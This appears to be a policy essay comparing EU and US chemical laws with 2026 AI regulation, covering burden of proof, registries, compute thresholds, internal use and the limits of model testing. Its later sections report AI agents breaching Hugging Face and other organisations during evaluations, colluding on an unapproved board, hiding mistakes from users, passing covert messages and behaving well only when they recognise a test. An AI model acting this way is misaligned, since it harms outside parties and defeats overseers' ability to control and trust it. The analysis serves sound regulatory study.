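People draw very different conclusions from the contrast between the two laws. Sachs defends what he calls the Strong Precautionary Principle. If a product poses a serious threat to health or the environment, regulation should apply by default, even if scientists do not fully understand the threat, and the company should have the burden of overcoming that presumption. For chemicals, he proposes a licensing system in which certain signs of danger trigger the presumption, with an "offramp" for companies that supply adequate proof.

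Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who headed the White House office that reviews regulations when Sachs was writing, thinks the principle gives no guidance. He calls it "literally paralyzing—forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". Suppose a company offers a new degreaser that might cause cancer, to replace one known to damage the liver. Allowing the new product could cause deaths, but so could blocking it, because the old one would stay in use. If precaution means avoiding any step that might do serious harm, it rules out both.

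Sachs replies that his principle sets who has to prove what, so it always leads to a decision. If the company proves nothing, the product stays off the market. The US government has approved drugs on this basis for decades without the process stalling. If the standard of proof lets a company weigh benefits against risks, the maker of the degreaser could argue that its product would prevent liver damage.

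This answers the charge of literal paralysis, but a company may still be unable to prove its case even when its new product is safer, and people then go on using the old one. How often this happens depends on whether the old product faces the same test.

The figures on new chemicals fit this version of Sunstein's objection better than his own. European companies were notifying more than 300 new substances a year under compulsory testing, so a duty to produce data did not paralyze them. The figures fell steeply in the United States after 2016, when Congress made new chemicals wait for the EPA's finding while most old ones stayed on sale unreviewed. Sachs also wants to regulate old chemicals more strictly, so the American experience counts only against adopting the half of his program that covers new ones by itself.

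None of the four kinds of evidence tests the whole program. No general chemicals law requires a license for ordinary substances, and REACH requires one only for the short list of substances that need authorisation. The results on test data strongly support making companies produce the data, but they do not show that companies should also have to persuade a regulator before selling each product.

Adelman doubted in 2010 that moving the burden of proof changes much in practice, and thought REACH had changed the rhetoric more than the substance for most chemicals. He expected regulators to use their discretion to soften the burden, as he thinks they have with drugs, and companies to exploit REACH's volume bands and its alternatives to testing. He was largely right about authorisation, where the Commission granted permissions on incomplete evidence until the courts stopped it, and about borrowed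 data in dossiers. But he wrote before most registrations arrived, and he underestimated how much information even a weakly enforced duty would produce.

### Whether the two laws can be combined

Applegate and Sachs disagree about how different the laws are. Applegate says many features of REACH make it the "Anti-TSCA", but that both laws fundamentally regulate chemicals one at a time, according to risk and with attention to cost. Sachs, in *Jumping the Pond*, treats REACH as a clear departure from the American model. The evidence supports Sachs on test data, since companies have supplied far more of it under REACH than under TSCA. But it supports Applegate on restrictions, because European authorities still have to prove an unacceptable risk, and they still take years to do so.

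Applegate thinks Congress could reform TSCA by combining the two laws, because they have so much in common. He would have regulators consistently eliminate the most dangerous chemicals, require safety plans for the rest, and give companies steady incentives to find safer substitutes. Regulators would act before they were certain, rely mainly on information that already exists, and publish more of it.

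When he wrote this in 2008, there was hardly any existing information to rely on for most American chemicals. REACH has made the idea more practical, because the EPA could use European dossiers to choose which chemicals to examine without ordering tests. But it would depend on companies choosing to sell in Europe and on ECHA checking the dossiers. Of the 138 PFAS in the evidence map, 70 had no toxicity information in ECHA's records, so American regulators would still need their own power to demand data for many of the chemicals that worry people most.

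Applegate's plan to eliminate the most dangerous chemicals is harder to judge. Europe has tried something similar through authorisation, but researchers cannot separate its effect from other causes in the phthalate data. The case for Applegate's plan rests on the known hazards of particular chemicals rather than on a measured difference between the two populations.

### The charge that Europe ignores exposure and cost

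The Independent Institute's briefing argues that the precautionary principle ignores people who lose a useful product to a ban. It also says that listing a chemical as suspect may prevent anyone from learning whether it is dangerous, because companies stop using it and researchers have less to study.

The argument about learning is good, and REACH has a version of the problem, since a company can generally avoid required tests by stopping production. The description of European law as based on hazard alone is less accurate. Hazard alone can put a substance on ECHA's candidate list, but regulators can also consider exposure and economic effects when they decide on authorisation and restriction. The criticism fits the candidate list and the bans on cosmetic ingredients much better than REACH as a whole.

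Industry lawyers make a related point about the US law. Bergeson & Campbell's *Chemical Innovation and New TSCA* stresses that the EPA must protect health without placing undue burdens on innovation. The fall in new chemicals since 2016 gives them a real grievance. But as Uyesato and Bergkamp point out in *Reformed TSCA and REACH*, Congress did not copy European-style testing, so the fall is weak evidence against it.

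The Independent Institute says that a rule costing more than $35.7 million for each life it saves will do more harm than good to health, because people who pay for it through higher prices or lower wages have less to spend on their own safety. The poor lose most. The 1989 ban on asbestos pipe, at $43 million to $76 million per life saved, would have failed this test, while the ban on asbestos gaskets, at $6 million to $8 million, would have passed. The test can therefore help separate good restrictions from bad ones, but it cannot yet be used to judge REACH, because estimates of that law's health benefits come largely from forecasts.

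The briefing favors leaving chemical risks to the courts, where people who suffer harm can sue. It concedes that lawsuits alone do not account for harm that has not yet happened. Applegate adds that plaintiffs often cannot prove which chemical caused a disease, so companies can expect to pay for only part of the harm they cause. Plaintiffs also need toxicity data, and when the law let companies decide whether to test, most new chemicals reached the EPA without any. Lawsuits may be a useful addition to regulation, but they would work better if the law already required testing.

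## AI rules in 2026 set beside the chemical laws

Few people writing about AI have used chemical law in any detail. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), a blog post that Leigh Dodds calls a thought experiment, applies REACH's principle of "no data, no market" to AI. Makers of well-defined applications, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, would register their systems, test them by agreed protocols, and share data and costs as companies selling the same chemical do. Other companies might eventually be able to reuse the trained models. Dodds acknowledges that data about people raise privacy problems that data about chemicals do not, and that companies can share costs only if their products need similar data. But he describes REACH as making companies demonstrate that their substances are safe, which is true of authorisation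 but not of ordinary registration.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites REACH, along with US registers of drugs and nuclear devices, as a precedent for making developers register their most advanced models before release. Developers would report each model's size, training data, computing power and test results, and would have to confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The twice-yearly check addresses a problem ECHA has had with out-of-date dossiers. The registry would not require licences or set mandatory safety standards, so developers would have to supply data but not persuade anyone that their models are safe. In that respect, the registry resembles REACH registration more closely than Dodds's proposal does.

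Two other works concern models that a developer uses in-house. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety group Apollo Research, draws on TSCA's rules for research and test marketing. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) uses REACH to interpret the research exemptions in the EU's AI law.

Two papers that argue for demanding more evidence from AI developers do not use chemical law as an example. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) takes its examples from nuclear power, electrical equipment, aviation and infant cribs. Designers of a nuclear reactor, for instance, must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where companies called for more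 research to delay regulation. Chemical law would have suited the case for demanding more evidence better in one respect, because nobody had produced any evidence for most chemicals, whereas tobacco companies disputed evidence that scientists already had.

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* makes a looser comparison, suggesting that some harms from AI may build up at low doses in people whom nobody can identify individually. It also warns that every analogy for AI is "an argument about who should be in charge of it". Chemical law puts a specialist agency in charge, which is a contested choice for AI.

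### The rules as they stand

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU and California both measure a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

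| Rule | Whom it covers | What they must supply | If they fail to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties normally starting above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation; for the heavier tier, evaluations, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | Fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the European Commission can also order a model off the market |
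| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties limited to companies with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Published safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours | Penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
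| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | No legal penalty |

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would go further than the accord or either state law. It would set up an evaluation program at the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing advanced systems without complying with it.

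### Who supplies the evidence

When REACH required companies to supply data on chemicals, they supplied far more than American companies had volunteered. The EU's AI Act likewise requires providers of the most powerful models to test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards. California requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, along with a summary of the results, but lets them choose the tests.

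Few other governments require this much. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and 19 countries that have no leading AI developer. None of the 19 countries legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Only 22 percent of the provisions found in the study were in binding law.

Casper and colleagues explain why a developer may write little down unless a law requires it. They cite legal advice that companies should not record dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a possible defect can later help a plaintiff win. Wagner gave much the same reason for chemical companies' reluctance to run tests. Casper and colleagues propose requiring documentation and letting courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed in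 February 2025 had given courts that power.

One objection to the parallel is that AI developers already test their products. Many makers of new chemicals filed no toxicity data under TSCA, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all publicly committed to risk assessments. A legal duty may therefore add fewer tests than REACH did, but outsiders could still learn more from it. After users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes produced threats against them, Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on its causes. Companies can also be slow to keep voluntary promises, as many were in the American chemical testing program of 1998.

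European data on AI models may also help other countries less than REACH data have. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but supply full documentation only in Europe, because the extra paperwork costs little compared with building the model. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so customers everywhere would benefit from them. But a foreign regulator would lack the test results unless the developer published them, whereas anyone can search ECHA's database.

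### What happens when the evidence is missing

A new substance stays off the EU market until its maker has filed a complete dossier, though poor dossiers usually get through. Neither the EU nor California makes AI developers pass even that check, or prove that a model is safe, before releasing it. An EU provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the higher tier, but it does not need approval to release the model. A California developer must publish its report by the time it releases the model. Failing to publish can lead to a penalty but does not stop the release.

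For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, and California's would be $1 million per violation. The company might find it cheaper to pay the California fine than to delay a release by a day. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits would probably matter more to it than the fine.

Wasil and colleagues would reverse the default by requiring developers to show that their risk is acceptable before going ahead. A regulator would set the highest acceptable probability for each kind of disaster. Their illustrative limit for biological weapons is 1 in 100,000, but it is unclear what the probability refers to. If it applied to each release, and companies released 20 models a year for ten years, each just within the limit, the total probability of such a disaster over the decade would be about 0.2 percent. A limit for the whole industry would have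 to be divided among the companies. The closest chemical procedure is authorisation by the "adequate control" route, but that covers only substances whose hazards the authorities have already established.

Opponents of such a default can point out that European tests of new substances had given lawmakers some idea how many chemicals were hazardous. There is no comparable figure for AI. Casper and colleagues quote two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that nobody has past data to calibrate estimates of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Without such data, a regulator cannot say how many useful models a gate would hold back for each dangerous one it stopped. A group of 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani therefore wants governments to require strong evidence of a risk before they adopt policies that would be hard to reverse.

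Casper and colleagues fairly complain that five of the 17 had industry affiliations that the article did not list, but this does not answer the article's argument. Their better reply separates rules on what developers may do from rules on how they work and what they record. Limited scientific understanding can justify postponing a ban on a model, but it makes registration, risk assessments and incident reports more urgent, because these produce the missing evidence. This is close to separating the burden of proof from the burden of producing data. It leaves open who should win if the developer supplies everything asked for and the risk remains unclear.

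### Models already released

TSCA let the chemicals on its first inventory stay on sale without tests, while REACH gave makers of existing chemicals up to 11 years to register them. The AI Act gives providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, two years to comply, until August 2, 2027, so in December 2026 they still have eight months left. SB 53 requires a report only for new or substantially modified models.

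McKernon and colleagues suggest deliberately exempting existing models by setting their registry's threshold above the models available when they wrote, but low enough to catch the next generation. Developers would need to keep full entries only for the most capable models in each family, as if a chemical company had to keep full records only for the most toxic solvents in a group. This saves work, but it relies on the less capable models having the same safeguards.

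Exempting existing products probably does less harm with AI than it did with chemicals. An untested solvent can stay on sale for fifty years, but AI developers replace their leading models every year or so, and the old ones lose customers because they work less well. An exemption for old models therefore matters less over time, without anyone enforcing a deadline.

The exception is a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the right computers can run such a model, nobody can recall the copies, and people can improve them for years. Lawmakers must decide when an altered model counts as a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, another company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵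 operations, that means more than 10²⁵. A company that removed the model's safeguards with less compute than that would not become the provider, although its change might matter much more to safety.

### Tonnage and training compute

REACH imposes heavier duties for larger tonnages of a chemical, and AI laws do so for models trained with more compute. Officials can check both measures without first having evidence of harm, which is how REACH avoided the problem with section 4 of TSCA. But tonnage is a proxy for exposure, while compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, which is closer to hazard.

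Suppose one developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and lets 50 engineers use it, while another trains one with 8 × 10²⁴ and has 100 million users. A compute threshold puts the first model in the highest tier and the second below it. A tonnage threshold that counted users in place of tonnes would do the reverse. The AI Act partly corrects for this, since the Commission can move a model below the compute threshold into the higher tier, and one of the criteria is how many users it has. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not belong in the higher tier, but it must support that argument with evidence, so it bears the burden of proof on this point.

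Compute is also a less stable measure than weight, because researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations, and developers can extend a finished model by connecting it to search engines and other software. A threshold that catches every dangerous model one year may miss some the next. Casper and colleagues accept that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but they defend using it for registration because the worst result of a mistake is unnecessary paperwork for some companies. They would want costs and benefits weighed carefully before anyone used a threshold to keep models off the market.

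The main alternative is to regulate the use instead of the model. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has made employers liable if they use AI in ways that discriminate against workers, whatever model they use. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters of use-based rules say they leave developers free to experiment, while supporters of model-based rules say they leave users free. It finds serious objections to both, and thinks use-based rules can be even more onerous. Regulating by use is also difficult under American chemical law, because the methylene chloride ruling requires a separate finding of risk for each use the EPA restricts.

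### Research and internal use

Both chemical laws relax their rules for research but limit who may be exposed. Under the EPA's regulations, a company may make small quantities of a new chemical solely for research without filing a premanufacture notice. The company must still review the information it has about health risks and warn everyone who may come into contact with the substance.

Test marketing, in which a company tries out a product on a limited group of customers, has stricter rules. According to Stix and colleagues, the company must apply to the EPA with all its existing health and environmental data and state how long the trial will last, the maximum quantity, and the maximum number of people who will receive the chemical or be exposed to it. It must also show that the trial "will not present" an unreasonable risk. This is stricter than the "not likely to present" test for full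 commercial sale, and the company has the burden of proof. A company can meet the standard because it covers only a small trial.

Stix and colleagues draw on this to propose that a developer fix in advance which staff may use an advanced model internally and for what purposes. They would add tests for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, and an oversight board to decide whether internal use can begin. But they address these recommendations to companies and leave government intervention for later work. In test marketing, a company must keep to the limits because it needs the EPA's permission. Without an official who can refuse, a developer could loosen its own limits when a project was urgent, which is when they would matter most.

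Internal use matters because developers have their best models before anyone else does. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

Whether the AI Act covers such use is unsettled. The Act applies when a provider puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". Pistillo argues that this can cover a developer's own staff. But Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a product enters service. The Act does not define scientific research, so he turns to REACH, which treats scientific research more leniently than research aimed at a product. He extracts two criteria:

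- **Scale.** Scientific research under REACH uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, in controlled conditions.
- **Purpose.** Product research develops or improves something that a company will make or sell.

By these criteria, building a deliberately flawed model to study the flaw would count as scientific research, as would training a small model to learn how its internal computations work. Finding a way to use computer chips more efficiently would be product research, and the Act would apply to a system that a developer put into service for that purpose.

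Pistillo himself doubts how far the comparison goes. Scientific research can be enormous in scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law describes it without mentioning scale. Purpose is also hard to judge, because a discovery about how models learn may become the basis of a company's next product.

The comparison is also weak because REACH requires a company to notify ECHA of product research that it wants to exempt, while the AI Act requires no notice of such research on a model until the model enters service. Judges could borrow REACH's definitions to sort research projects, but nobody would have to tell the Commission that a project existed. California's SB 53 does better, because it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state regular summaries.

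### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking ability at the time. METR reported in August 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

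The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, nine days after the attack began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), even though it had the best access to the evidence.

A rule that blocks sales until a product is shown to be safe would not have stopped this breach, because the agents were working inside OpenAI's own evaluation and not for a customer. Limits on test marketing would not have stopped it either, because they cap how many people receive a chemical, and Hugging Face had received nothing. REACH exempts scientific research only under controlled conditions, and here the controls failed. A law requiring tests of a model's hacking ability before release would have called for the kind of test that led to the breach.

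Schwab and colleagues report that, across ten evaluation runs, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

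California's reporting rule may not cover such cases. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nothing suggests that the Hugging Face breach injured anyone. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the California and EU incident rules that found no duty to report near misses. TSCA's duty to report a substantial risk at least applies before anyone has proved an injury.

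A defender of sales rules could reply that chemical law does not rely on them for factory accidents either, since other laws cover leaks, explosions and worker safety. That is a good reason not to judge a sales rule by the Hugging Face breach, but AI has no equivalent set of factory laws.

Another precedent in the primer by Stix and colleagues fits the breach better than anything in TSCA. US law forbids anyone to possess certain dangerous germs and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, without a certificate from the Department of Health and Human Services. Applicants need a security plan, a biosafety plan and an incident response plan before they start work, whether or not they intend to sell anything. The weakness of this approach is that it covers only listed agents that scientists already know to be dangerous. An AI developer may not learn what a new model can do until it runs the tests that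 the certificate would cover, so the duty would have to begin with something known in advance, such as the compute used or a plan to test the model's hacking ability.

### Staff and legal footing

The EPA's chemical reviews have suffered from too few staff, missed deadlines and unfavorable rulings. Most AI regulators are newer to the subject and have less power. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and almost none of those that evaluate models could act on what they found. California sends its incident reports to the state's emergency services office, and New York is placing its new office inside its financial regulator. The European Commission has real powers, including fines, but could not start enforcing its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

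SB 53 defines the harm it covers more clearly than TSCA, which leaves "unreasonable risk" undefined. Under the California law, a catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no probability threshold for meeting that test. The numerical limits that Wasil and colleagues suggest would fill this gap, though a court would still have to decide whether a developer's estimate was believable.

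The court rulings on chemicals may be a poor guide for now, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an agency ban a model for being too risky. Courts therefore have no ban or finding of risk to review. The AI laws could instead be challenged under the First Amendment, because they make companies publish statements. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law on those grounds, which required social media companies to report on how they moderate content. In December 2025 President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

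If Congress let an agency keep a model off the market, the agency, like the EPA, would need evidence to support each refusal, and judges would decide for themselves what the law's standard of risk meant. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, a developer that failed to take part in the evaluation could not release its system. A ban on those grounds would be easier to defend in court than a finding that the system was too dangerous, because the agency would have to show only that the developer had not taken part.

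## How AI models differ from chemicals as objects of proof

To find precedents for governing AI inside companies, Stix and colleagues reviewed seven fields, including nuclear research and experimental aircraft. They paid most attention to new chemicals, new pesticides, and dangerous germs and toxins, because harm from these can spread quickly and widely and be hard to reverse. But products with similar dangers can still need different proof of safety. A company can prove only what its tests can show, and models are harder to test than molecules in several ways.

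### Tests that everyone accepts

Under REACH, a company generally has to test its chemicals by methods that EU law sets out or recognises. Many come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, whose guidelines specify details such as the number of animals. Because the guidelines define what a 90-day study is, ECHA can order one without arguing over the definition, though following a guideline does not make rats a good substitute for people.

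Governments have agreed no such list for AI. In September 2026 OpenAI was still calling for international standards to create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The best-known yardstick is the time horizon, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then runs a model on each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a curve to the results, which amounts to

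p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h.

METR estimated the time horizon h of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence with which to set an upper limit on its ability. No task in the set took a person more than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

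Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model with a 12-hour horizon could carry out an attack that would take a person 120 hours. The formula gives a 9 percent chance if k is 1 and 17 percent if k is 0.7. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 61 percent or 84 percent. Repetition probably helps less than that, because METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon. A test set with no 120-hour tasks cannot show which estimate is closest. The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for models between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

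METR has had trouble keeping the test hard enough for the strongest models. It enlarged the task set early in 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new version nearly saturated. In May it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An update on November 20 added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the strongest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

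When a model scores near the maximum on a test, the result establishes only a lower limit on its capability. A developer that wants to show its model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper limit, which such a test cannot provide. Similarly, a rat study in which every animal falls ill at the lowest dose proves that the chemical is toxic but cannot identify a safe dose.

This is a strong argument against writing a fixed list of AI tests into law, because the list would need amending within months, but a much weaker argument against making developers pay for tests. METR is a nonprofit with limited capacity, and in mid-2026 it had no time-horizon estimate for several recent models.

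### Passing a test and behaving well in use

Time horizons measure what a model can do. A further problem with tests of what it will do is that the model may recognise them as tests. Since 2025, Apollo Research and Anthropic have both reported models that wrote in their reasoning that a task looked like a test.

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and running more trials does not correct for this. Suppose a model deceives its users in 1 percent of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. In 1,000 trials, testers should expect to see two deceptions instead of ten. Running 100,000 trials would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.2 percent instead of 1 percent. Repeating a rat study also cannot show whether people react to a chemical as rats do, but the rats do not react differently because someone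 is studying the chemical.

Rare failures are hard to find even if the model never recognises a test. If testers see no failures in n independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be almost 1 in 10,000. If users gave the model 100 million tasks a day, it could fail nearly 10,000 times daily. Toxicologists face the same difficulty, since a group of 50 rats cannot reveal a risk of 1 in 100,000, so they give the rats high doses and estimate the effect of low ones. AI testers can try hard to provoke failures, but they have no agreed way to turn the results into a failure rate for ordinary use.

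Some failures have reached the outside world. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The models had hidden mistakes from users, left instructions for future versions of themselves, and used websites to pass messages. OpenAI said the reports did not show how often such behaviour occurs.

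Capability tests, by contrast, often overstate what models can do in real use. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while real work is messier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers or threaten society.

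These are good reasons not to forecast the economy from METR's chart. In a safety test, though, overstating a model's ability is a less serious mistake than understating it. The criticism also applies less to hacking than to most work, because an attack either gets into a computer or does not, so its success is clear in much the same way as on an automatically scored task.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor its use, whereas a solvent maker cannot watch its customers' workshops. The suppliers of chromium trioxide lost their authorisation largely because they had measured exposure at so few of their customers' sites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors use in most internal and external settings. This ability strengthens the case for making developers supply evidence after release, the period about which tests before release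 prove least.

### A product that changes after the test

A sound study of a solvent stays valid because the molecule does not change. That is why REACH can require competitors to share studies, and why companies can sometimes rely on results from a similar substance.

Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Internal tests had found that the new version deceived users more than its predecessor did and acted without permission more often, as thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, citing an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. If OpenAI had used GPT-6 Astra's results for the new version, as chemical companies are allowed to do with related molecules, it would have missed the change.

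A model's abilities also depend on what people connect to it. METR tests each model inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and adjusts the scaffold before measuring. A customer with a better scaffold may be able to do more with the same model.

So a single proof before release is less useful for a model than for a chemical. A duty to repeat the proof fits the developer best, because the developer decides when to retrain its model and is the first to know. Changes by other companies would need something like REACH's rule for downstream users, who generally have to assess any use that their supplier's safety report does not cover. A bank that connected a model to its payment system would then have to assess the connection.

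That would not work for anonymous users of a model whose weights are public, so the developer would have to prove in advance that the model would stay safe whatever those users did to it. For a highly capable model, this could amount to a ban on publishing the weights, which would also deprive researchers and small companies of a model they could study and adapt.

### Months instead of decades

Asbestos cancers usually appear decades after exposure, so a government that waits for proof of harm acts too late to protect the workers exposed in the meantime. That is one of the best arguments for testing chemicals before sale, but it applies less to AI failures that show up quickly. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents in nine days, and a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers much faster than a manufacturer can remove asbestos from buildings.

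That only helps if the damage is reversible and someone with the power to act notices it in time. The EPA took more than seven years to evaluate and ban one form of asbestos. A regulator working at that pace would finish its case against a model long after the developer had replaced it, so in practice the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof.

Chemical procedures are also too slow to borrow directly. ECHA can take more than ten months to approve a company's plan for a long-term test. If the length of tasks that the strongest models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about sevenfold during a wait that long. Naam gives a reason to discount the sevenfold estimate, since OpenAI's internal data from June to October showed much slower growth on real work at an 80 percent success rate.

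However, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR thought that AI's help with the research explained most of the change. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that each round of development leaves less time to check a new model before it helps build the next one. If so, safety would have to be proven before internal use, whereas chemical law mostly requires proof before sale.

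Delays also matter more for AI models than for chemicals because models are replaced faster. A 90-day review takes up about half a percent of the commercial life of a solvent that sells for fifty years, but about a quarter of the life of a model that leads the market for one year. A rule that delayed every developer equally would reduce the commercial loss, but users would still have to wait, and the rule would not bind developers abroad.

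### A few models from a few companies

ECHA has had to deal with more than 20,000 substances and checked the dossiers for only 196 of them in 2025. If six AI developers each released five major versions a year, a regulator would have 30 files to read and could examine them all before release, which ECHA never had the staff to do for chemicals. Each file would be far more complicated than a chemical dossier, but the regulator could assign far more people to each one.

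AI developers can also afford testing more easily. For a European company with a minor new solvent, basic tests could cost more than eight years of sales. For an AI developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, $50 million of testing would be 0.25 percent of one year's sales. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, see developers' wealth and small number as reasons to demand more from them, but doubt whether the number will stay small.

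Having few models to review also has drawbacks. European officials learned from tests of hundreds of new chemicals that about 70 percent were hazardous in some way, but 30 models a year would not reveal much about how often models are dangerous. Wrongly rejecting a model could affect millions of people, whereas wrongly rejecting a solvent usually inconveniences a few customers. Regulators who deal with the same six companies every month may also come to depend on them for expertise. On balance, the small number strengthens the case, because officials could read what companies send them, and their inability to do so under REACH weakened that law more than any other obstacle.

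### Who should bear the risk of a missing test

Opponents of a duty to prove safety can argue that it makes no sense without valid tests. A strict regulator would have to refuse every model, in effect a ban that no legislature had voted for, while a lenient one would accept any documents it received, making the duty a formality. European chemical law has come close to both outcomes. Registration let many poor dossiers through, and strict court rulings led the Commission to seek to replace authorisation for chromium(VI).

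Supporters reply that developers have the most knowledge and money, so they should bear the risk that no test exists. A developer that cannot sell a model without a valid test has a strong reason to pay for one, but if it can sell in the meantime, a better test can only cost it money. Consistent with this argument, many American chemical companies filed notices without a mutation test that cost about $2,000.

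The second argument is stronger, but it shows only who should pay. A developer that designs the test for its own product has a reason to make it easy. A university scientist created the Ames test and a nonprofit created the time horizon measure, so the party with the burden of proof need not invent the test. Developers cannot yet rely on their models to design tests either. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. Governments agreed on the OECD's chemical test methods, but a body run by three developers would have a conflict of interest unless outsiders had a say in its tests.

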